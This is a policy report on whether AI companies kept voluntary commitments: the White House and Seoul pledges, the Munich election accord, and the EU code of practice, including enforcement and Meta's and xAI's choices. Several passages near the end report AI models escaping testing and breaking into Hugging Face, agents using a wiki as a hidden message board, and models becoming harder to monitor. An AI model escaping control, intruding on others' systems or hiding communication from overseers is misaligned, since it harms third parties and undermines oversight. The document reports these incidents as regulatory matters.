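The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that listed each of its commitments alongside what it had done. Several White House commitments disappeared from that page in early 2025, so even the best example depended on the company's willingness to maintain it. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, reported that only a handful of the signing companies would comment publicly on whether they were sticking to the commitments.

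### What companies reported when somebody asked

In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to the 27 companies that had by then signed the Munich election accord, up from 20. It asked them about the accord and, if they had also signed the White House commitments, about those too. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), gives ratings only for the Munich accord.

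The companies had three chances to report on their eight election promises. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's own website or answered the Brennan Center. On average, the reports covered only about two-thirds of the promises. Only Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times.

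Companies were evidently much more willing to answer a powerful senator than a website or a nonprofit. Warner's letter is also one of the few cases in which an American official asked signatories in writing what they had done. If officials had asked regularly, they would have had something besides signatures to judge companies by.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) describes serious limits to the ratings. The reviewers accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside information. They also counted silence as failure, and almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings resulted from companies not submitting reports. Google got two different ratings for the same promise to educate the public. Its website update, which mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, earned a partial rating. Its letter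 to Warner, which listed election information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy, earned a full one. Google's conduct was the same in both cases, so the ratings differed because of how much it wrote.

The Brennan Center concluded that the lack of compulsory reporting let many companies claim goodwill for signing without having to account for what they did next. The Center had itself praised the signatories in 2024, so its criticism applies partly to its own response.

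In Amazon's reply about the White House commitments, Schrantz (2025) described extensive testing of the company's Nova models "across a range of threat domains" but gave no results. Google's reply, from the same set, went through the promises one by one and cited newer signatures as evidence that it had kept two of them. Under the promise to share information with companies and governments, it listed its signing of the Seoul commitments. Under the promise to mark AI-generated content, it listed the Munich accord, along with real technical work on its SynthID watermark.

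### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because signatories had to publish their safety frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing nonprofit METR, names 12 signatories with a framework, six without one, and two that published something else.

| What the signatory did | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
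| Published one in early February 2025, around the time of the French summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Had only a draft in February 2025 and published the final version that August | xAI |
| Published a risk assessment in 2025, after joining days before the summit | Nvidia |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
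| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December 2025, still listed 12 companies with published frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu had not published one when the 2026 *AI Safety Index* came out, more than a year after the deadline.

Mistral may have a framework that it hasn't published. It signed the whole EU code, which requires a company with a systemic-risk model to send its framework to the AI Office but doesn't always require the company to publish it. An unpublished framework might therefore satisfy the code, but the Seoul text asked companies to publish theirs.

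The Seoul record is better evidence that signing changed conduct than anything in the White House study. All 12 companies on METR's list had signed, including Magic, which published its framework before joining. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. Companies that already intended to write a framework may have been more willing to sign, so the comparison doesn't prove that the commitments led companies to publish. The five frameworks that appeared around the summit are stronger evidence that they did. The comparison would be harder to make now, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, whether or not they signed anything.

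### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a weak document. METR recorded whether each framework had the thresholds and halting conditions at the core of the Seoul commitments. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the 20 signatories had all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies have since revised their frameworks, and some have weakened their promises to pause, so fewer may now have all three.

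METR recorded only whether an element was present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

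The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that combined the best parts of all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so the companies could have done much better by copying one another. The graders disclosed that their employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, which came third. They graded only the documents, so a careless company with a detailed framework could score higher than a careful one with a brief framework.

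xAI's record shows why the text and the conduct need separate checks. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework appeared the following month without them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model's abilities and test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. xAI could argue that a draft did not bind it. But the draft was all it had, five months after the deadline for a finished framework.

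### Early evidence on the EU code

The EU code is newer, and the AI Office could not fine anyone for most of the code's existence. The best-documented failure concerns a duty in the AI Act itself. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, so that authors and others can find out whether a company used their work.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office had published the template almost six months earlier, and several major providers had released updated models since then. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that three companies had released new models without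 adequate summaries after signing the code.

It is clearer that these companies neglected a legal duty than that they broke a signed promise. Open Future, a European think tank, argues that they committed themselves to the summaries by signing. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* advises that the code does not cover the duty to disclose training content. If the lawyers are right, a company could follow the code fully and still break the Act. But signing is supposed to give officials more confidence that a company will obey the law, and some signatories did not obey it on this point. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* suggested that companies were exploiting the months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

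Outsiders know much less about the safety chapter, since companies send their safety documents to the AI Office. The Office also meets signatories in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, one meeting dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had warned that standards could fall across the industry if companies measure risk against their competitors.

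The same meeting covered a copyright measure that outsiders can check. Signatories must let rightsholders find out which web crawlers they use to collect training data and whether those crawlers obey websites' instructions to stay away. Nobody appears to have published an audit of whether all the signatories comply.

In August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to examine models, order corrections and impose fines. That month *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. He was unhappy that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the code's safety chapter, which requires companies to report serious incidents to the Office. Public evidence doesn't show whether the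 break-in met the code's definition of a serious incident, or whether OpenAI also reported it privately.

The Office sent its first requests for information later that month. The Act also binds companies that refused to sign the code, so the Office could ask signatories and non-signatories the same questions and compare their answers. No outside researcher has been able to make that comparison for the safety chapter.

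## What does signing the EU code give a company in law and in practice?

Signing the EU code gives a company an easier way to show that it complies with the AI Act and some favourable treatment from the European Commission. The Commission described that treatment loosely, so it is often unclear whether a company earns it by signing the code or by following it. The Commission's first enforcement decisions, from August 2026 onwards, are better evidence of what it meant.

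### How the Act treats a signatory

Suppose a company has signed the whole code and is about to release a model in Europe whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Its signature matters at four points in the Act:

1. Article 53 gives every provider duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Article 55 adds duties to assess and limit systemic risk, which this model is presumed to pose. Both articles apply whether or not the company signs.
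2. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let the company rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets those duties, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical standard). A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.
3. Article 56 provides for the codes themselves. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed by 1 August 2025 that this code was adequate for the purpose.
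4. Article 101 requires the Commission, when it sets a fine, to take account of commitments the company made in a code.

The main legal benefit of signing is that a company can rely on the code to show that it complies with the law, but this benefit is limited. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, but not if it follows the code. The main practical advantage is that a signatory knows in advance what evidence the Commission expects. It can document that it has carried out the code's measures, while a company that didn't sign has to persuade officials that its own measures are as good.

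The effect of signing on fines is less clear. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. One with turnover of €40 million could in principle face a fine of €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

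Article 101 doesn't specify how much code commitments should change a fine, or in which direction. On the day the Commission confirmed the code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. That is the natural reading, since the clause is presumably meant to encourage companies to commit. But the clause refers to commitments "made" in codes and doesn't mention whether they were kept, so the Commission could also decide that a company that promised a safeguard and neglected it deserves a larger fine than one that never promised it.

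The same clause covers a second kind of commitment, under Article 93. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), explains that the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering it to do anything. The provider can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time.

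The Commission can fine any provider, including a signatory, that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. Signing also does not bind the courts. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, the law firm William Fry pointed out that rightsholders can still take action against a signatory they believe has misused their work.

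### What the Commission promised

The Commission offered signatories more than the Act did. As the Commission worded its offer, some benefits depend on signing the code and others on following it.

| Benefit | Who gets it, in the Commission's words | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler compliance and less administrative work | "Providers who sign" (July 2025 invitation); those who sign and show compliance "by adhering to the code" (main page) | Unclear |
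| More legal certainty and trust | Signatories who show compliance "by adhering to the code" | Following the code |
| Supervision centred on the code | "Signatories" (invitation); providers "that adhere" (questions and answers) | Unclear |
| Fewer requests for information and for access to models | Implied by a warning to providers "that don't adhere" | Following the code, on its face |
| Tolerance of incomplete compliance until August 2026 | Providers that had not fully carried out the commitments after signing | Signing |
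| A seat on the Signatory Taskforce | Signatories that choose to join | Signing |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the word "adhere", which the European Commission uses in two senses. In its questions and answers on signing, it writes that it will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code", which must refer to conduct, since a signature doesn't need monitoring. But in the answers that accompanied the final code, the Commission promised tolerance to providers "who adhere to the Code" if they "do not fully implement all commitments immediately after signing". Those providers haven't yet carried out all their commitments, so "adhere" can only mean that they have signed.

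The distinction between signing the code and following it matters most for trust, because an official or customer who sees a company's name on the European Commission's main page cannot tell whether the company has followed the code. A copy of the page that the Commission generated on 4 August 2025 offered "more legal certainty" than other ways of proving compliance. By September 2026, the Commission had expanded the offer to "more legal certainty and trust".

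A promise about supervision is useful to a company that expects to deal with the AI Office for years. If the Office checks a signatory against the code, the company knows roughly what officials will ask. A provider that has not signed may face more requests for information and for access so that officials can evaluate its models. The Commission explains that it will know less about how such a provider complies and will need more detail, including on changes made to its models throughout their lifecycle.

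That is a reasonable way to divide an inspector's time, but it puts pressure on companies to sign. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation goes too far, because a company can refuse and still sell its models in Europe. But the benefits of signing do put companies that refuse at a disadvantage.

#### Tolerance in the first year

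The Commission gave two versions of its promise to be lenient with signatories that didn't fully carry out their commitments straight away. In its questions and answers on signing, it said the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider the commitments broken. In its answers on the final code, it said the Office would not consider them broken and would not reproach the signatory for violating the AI Act. The Commission gave the example of the cybersecurity measures, which take time to put in place and which it had published only weeks before the duties began.

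This leniency toward signatories that had not yet complied was the clearest reward for signing alone. Its value was limited because the Commission couldn't fine any company, whether or not it had signed, until 2 August 2026. Signatories mainly gained an assurance that officials would not accuse them of breaking the law, and close cooperation intended to avoid delays in bringing their models to the European market.

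#### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office set up the Taskforce early in 2026 and chairs it. Most signatories joined, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026). Members exchange research and discuss how to apply the code. They may also comment on guidance documents, although the Office still holds public consultations. The Office must publish a list of members and short meeting summaries, leaving out commercially confidential material.

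The rules require only one meeting a year, but CADE reported that the fourth took place on 17 July 2026, about two weeks before enforcement began. It covered marginal-risk clauses, a contested part of the code. Members heard directly from their regulator how it would interpret them and could reply, while outsiders got a summary.

A seat therefore gives signatories early information and some influence over how officials interpret the code. A company only has to sign to get one. Having a seat might still improve compliance, because companies can ask what a vague measure requires before they get it wrong.

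### Who is on the list

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced that 26 companies had signed the code, and Euronews reported the number along with the best-known names, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. By September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21. xAI was listed separately both times. The two lists differ by more companies than the drop in the total suggests.

| Change between August 2025 and September 2026 | Companies |
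|---|---|
| Left the list | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
| Joined the list | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Stayed throughout | 18, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |

The list grew at first, and an undated copy of the European Commission's page has 28 names. By then Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and the French software company LINAGORA had joined, Re-AuditIA had gone, and a company called re-inventa had appeared. Seven more of the original names later disappeared, as did re-inventa.

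The Commission gives no reason for any of the departures. Some companies may have withdrawn by choice, perhaps as enforcement approached, and some probably never provided a general-purpose model. The Commission invited potential as well as current providers to sign, and a company could join by having a senior executive complete a form. A small firm might have signed and then learned from the Commission's guidelines, which explain which models count as general-purpose and who counts as their provider, that the duties didn't apply to it. None of the eight companies that left the original list is known as a major model developer.

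Every large developer that signed the full code in August 2025 was still on the list more than a year later, and the companies that left mattered little for systemic risk. The fall from 26 signatories to 21 could therefore mislead an official into thinking that support for the code had weakened. Officials could learn almost nothing from the original count about how much of the market's most capable technology the code covered. The count can also be confused with that for a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, whose list of more than 180 organisations the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

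Shortly before enforcement began, the European Commission wrote that most of the relevant providers "have signed and are implementing" the code. The AI Office had some basis for this, since it had been receiving documents and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers for a year. But it didn't publish any assessment that would let outsiders check the claim company by company.

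### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found them complicated, although each was headed "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler writes that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then.

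The news broke on 26 August in an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which appeared in French as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices"). There were two sets of questions. For some developers of the most advanced models, the Commission wanted to know:

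- how they protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

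#### Did signatories get an easier time?

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them and got no immediate reply, so the article's mention of them is not evidence that any of them received a request in August. Cornelißen reported that by mid-September the Commission still hadn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

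The requests went beyond the signatories. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. There were more than 30 of them, and the September list of signatories has only 22 companies, including xAI. Even if the Office wrote to every company on that list, at least nine recipients were non-signatories. On the longest known version of the list, the minimum would be two.

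On safety, the Office seems to have sent its requests mainly to companies it knew less about. Virkkunen said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. Cornelißen cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. This fits the Commission's warning that it would need to ask more of providers it knew less about.

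Signing may have helped a company get into that dialogue, since the Taskforce brings signatories together with the Office. But the Commission says it holds compliance dialogues with providers in general. A non-signatory could presumably have avoided a formal request by answering the Office's questions informally, and a signatory that didn't answer could have received one. Without the companies' names, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether signing or talking to the Office spared a company a formal request.

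On copyright, the Commission selected companies by their conduct, writing to those that had failed to publish a document or to reply. Virkkunen mentioned no exception for signatories, so any signatory that still lacked a training-data summary in August should have received a letter. Officials were checking a legal duty that signing the code did not fulfil, and anyone can see whether a company has neglected it.

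The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't reply gets a second request and can then be fined for not replying. Mätzler says the AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. These could give officials evidence from sources other than the providers, which was largely missing from the first year of dialogue.

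### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the code's most prominent signatories were the first companies publicly known to face formal questions about particular incidents, namely their models' break-ins during testing that summer, including the one at Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

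Officials had other sources of information by then. OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, though Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Cornelißen also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

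The AI Office sent the formal requests in October. It had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises in detail. So both companies got the informal treatment the Commission had promised until their answers fell short. These reports don't mention a request to Meta, which didn't sign and had also disclosed a break-in by one of its models, but a request may have gone unreported.

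*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are about what the companies did, so a company could not answer them by pointing to its signature.

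#### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies may have a legal defence unrelated to the code. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and the incidents happened before the models involved were on the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

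A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why officials care, but it doesn't settle whether an escaped model has been placed on the market in the sense the Act requires.

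Signing the code probably doesn't change the answer. Its safety chapter asks signatories to manage risks during development as well as after release, so OpenAI and Anthropic have made a promise that covers the period in dispute. But the Commission says the code creates no new obligations and doesn't extend existing ones. If Scannell is right about the Act, the Commission could tell the two companies they had broken a promise but couldn't fine them for it.

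Formal investigations now look likely. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

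In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, the Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain asked EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code fully. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those on computing power and test results.

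Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* predicted that the Office's first choices would determine whether providers treated the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. So far the Office has questioned both companies that signed the code and companies that didn't, and it has put its toughest questions to two that signed all of it. If either case ends in a fine, the Commission will have to decide for the first time whether a signed commitment should reduce or increase it.

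## What happened to Meta for refusing the EU code and to xAI for signing one chapter?

Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025. Two weeks later Elon Musk's xAI agreed to its safety and security chapter and rejected the other two. By early December 2026, no investigation or penalty against either company under the AI Act had become public. The European Commission pursued Meta's platforms and X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires very large online platforms to assess and limit the risks their services create, whether or not their owners have signed the code.

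### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, eight days after the Commission published it. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan named no measure and did not distinguish between the chapters, so a reader couldn't tell whether Meta objected to safety testing, the copyright rules or something else.

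He also cited European businesses that shared his concerns, pointing to the "Stop the Clock" petition, in which 40 large businesses had asked for a pause in carrying out the rules (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). He warned that "over-reach" would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on them.

#### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan had a point about uncertainty. The Commission published its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models on the same day as his statement, only two weeks before the duties began. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also mentioned "legal uncertainties" when it discussed which approaches the code could include. Signing creates uncertainty too, because code commitments could either raise or lower a later fine. A company that expects a dispute with its regulator might prefer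 to make fewer commitments.

Refusing the code left Meta with the same uncertainty and the same duties under the Act, and it gave up the clearest way of showing that it met them. Uncertainty is a better reason to dislike the law or ask for more time than to turn down the main method of showing compliance.

#### Measures beyond the Act

The second ground is easier to test on copyright. The Act requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rightsholders who have reserved their rights. The code turns this into five measures, out of 40 across its three chapters, by the European Parliamentary Research Service's count. The measure on respecting reserved rights when crawling the web has five points. Signatories also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to name a contact for complaints from rightsholders.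 Neither promise appears in the Act's sentence on copyright policies.

So Kaplan was right that the code contains things the Act doesn't spell out, but his claim that it goes "far beyond the scope" of the Act is harder to defend. Article 56 provides for codes because the Act's duties are broad, and a code that added no detail would have been useless. The Commission also maintains that the code creates no new obligations. Kaplan's best reply would be that the Commission expects companies that refuse the code to compare their own measures with it, which makes the extra detail a benchmark for them too. That is a fair complaint, but refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the comparison.

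If copyright was the problem, Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI soon did. Meta had published its safety framework in February 2025, while xAI still had only a draft when it signed. An official who ranked the two companies by their signatures would have put xAI ahead on safety, although Meta had by then done more of what the chapter requires.

### Google signed with similar complaints

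Google and Meta had been on the same side only weeks earlier. Jackson reports that a group representing Apple, Google and Meta, along with several European companies, urged regulators in July to postpone the Act by at least two years. The EU rejected the request.

On 30 July Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced that Google would sign. He thought the final code came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier versions had, but said the Act and the code still risked slowing the development and use of AI. TechInformed quotes his worries about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The copyright worry is close to Kaplan's second ground. Microsoft also signed, though its vice-president for European government affairs, Nanna-Louise Linde, wrote that the Act "would benefit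 from simplification".

Google criticized the code in more detail than Meta did and still signed it. The two companies may have weighed the legal advantages of signing differently. Meta had also released its Llama models for anyone to download, which makes it harder to monitor them or limit their risks afterward. That can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral also releases downloadable models and signed the full code.

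The Commission's list of signatories doesn't record reservations. Google appears on the same terms as Anthropic, so an official reading the list couldn't tell that Google had lobbied to delay the law and still thought parts of the code were a mistake.

### xAI's single chapter

xAI announced its choice on 31 July, a day before the Commission published the first list. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), a Reuters report, quotes a statement that began by declaring that xAI "supports AI safety". The statement went on to describe requirements elsewhere in the Act and the code as "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions as over-reach.

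xAI was complaining about the Act as well as the code, and it couldn't opt out of the Act. The European Commission responded with one sentence beneath the list of signatories, noting that xAI would have to show that it met its transparency and copyright duties "via alternative adequate means". Officials added neither praise for the chapter xAI had accepted nor criticism of the two it hadn't.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains ten of the code's twelve commitments. Whatever xAI's motives, outsiders would find it hardest to catch a company breaking its word on that chapter, because the public can't read most of the documents the chapter produces. Authors and publishers, by contrast, could check some of the copyright promises for themselves.

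### Credit, refusal or both?

Reporters stated plainly that Meta had refused to sign the code. Kroet used the word "rebuff" in a headline, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) included Meta's reason. The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) lists an earlier story of its own headlined "Microsoft to sign EU AI code while Meta refuses compliance", which is wrong because Meta had refused to sign the code, not to comply with the Act.

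xAI's partial signature got a more mixed reading:

- Bertuzzi named xAI alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as companies that had "signed on", and contrasted them with Meta, which had "declined".
- The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added an update that xAI had "reluctantly agreed to support the Code of Practice", though it also quoted xAI's criticisms.
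- Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, wrote that xAI had "only" signed the safety chapter and still had to prove the rest by other means.
- TechInformed dealt with xAI straight after Meta, as another company that had held back.

Some writers gave xAI safety credit for its partial signature and others treated it as a refusal, depending partly on how much space they had. In a single paragraph, Bertuzzi gave xAI the full credit of a signatory, while longer articles had room to explain that it had signed only one chapter. A busy official who reads summaries would therefore have been more likely to think that xAI had signed the whole code.

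Members of the European Parliament said a great deal about xAI's chatbot Grok the following winter, but there appears to be no prominent response from them on record to either company's decision on the code, or to the companies that neither signed nor announced a refusal. TechInformed noted in one sentence that no Chinese developer was on the list, and Kroet's report on the 26 signatories discussed Google's doubts, Meta and xAI without mentioning the absence of Chinese developers. The list that the European Commission published in September 2026 still had no Chinese developer.

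That lack of coverage is odd, because the Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including a Chinese one. The most likely explanation is that reporters had nothing to quote. Kaplan gave them a short, angry statement from a famous company, while DeepSeek and Alibaba said nothing publicly. Meta got more criticism for explaining its refusal than they got for not signing and giving no reason. If officials judge companies by the coverage, companies have a reason not to explain a refusal.

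### The American reaction

The Trump administration took the companies' side against the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation followed a line that Vice President JD Vance had set out at the Paris summit in February 2025. Jackson recounts that Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" there and said the international approach should encourage AI and not "strangle it".

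Meta and xAI, both American companies, are the best evidence against the administration's charge. Meta refused the whole code and xAI refused two of its three chapters, yet sixteen months later no AI Act penalty for either had come to light. The administration would have had a stronger case against the Act, which, unlike the code, is compulsory.

The US administration was less tolerant of refusals when the request was its own. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that in June 2026 officials were pushing Meta to submit its AI for voluntary federal review. Meta was then the only major American developer that had not agreed. xAI had agreed in May to let the government test its models. No one has shown that Brussels put as much direct pressure on Meta over the code.

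### What followed for Meta

Kroet wrote in July 2025 that companies outside the code would "face more inspections", but there is no public evidence that Meta did. Meta may have received one of the August 2026 requests for information, since the Commission hasn't named the recipients, but the first recipients known by name, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole code. Meta has no seat on the Signatory Taskforce, but nobody outside the company can measure how much that has hurt it.

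Meta's known troubles with the Commission came from the DSA. On 10 July 2026, according to PPC Land, the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook, including features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, broke that law. On 3 December, it also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from millions of scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can reply to the findings before the Commission decides. A final decision on the scam advertisements could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, twice the percentage for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

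The scam case doesn't appear to be punishment for Meta's refusal to cooperate on AI. The Commission opened those proceedings in April 2024, 15 months before Kaplan's statement, and the finding concerns how Meta handles advertisements, which the code doesn't cover.

Meta lost no visible influence over the direction of the AI Act after refusing to sign. In July 2025 the EU turned down the request for a delay, but in May 2026 negotiators agreed to move the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in law enforcement, to 2027 and 2028. Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the changes through Parliament, told members that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The change didn't affect the duties on general-purpose models that Kaplan had complained about, and many companies and governments had wanted it, so Meta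 can't credit the delay to its refusal to sign.

### The 2026 code on AI-generated content

A year after refusing the first code, Meta signed the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. This code supports a separate duty in Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires companies to mark what their AI systems produce and to label deepfakes. The Commission published the final code on 20 July 2026, and the duty took effect on 2 August.

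The code has two sections. Section 1 is for providers, the companies that supply the AI systems. Providers that sign it promise to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive, to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), and to offer a free tool that detects their marks. Section 2 is for deployers, the companies that publish AI-generated material, and deals with visible labels. A company can sign one section or both, but the European Commission doesn't allow it to pick individual commitments within a section.

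Meta announced its signature on 28 July. Markus Reinisch, its vice-president for public policy in Europe, wrote that people should have tools to identify synthetic media and said Meta had worked on labels since February 2024. He also warned that a growing number of labels risked "overwhelming people" and adding regulatory complexity for companies. Google had signed this code four days earlier with much the same warning.

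PPC Land notes that Meta could consistently refuse one code and accept the other because they cover different duties. Meta was already marking AI content and had helped develop industry standards for doing so, whereas the code it refused would have committed it to new dealings with the AI Office over its most advanced models. On this reading, Meta signed the code that was close to its existing practice, as the largest companies did with the White House commitments in 2023.

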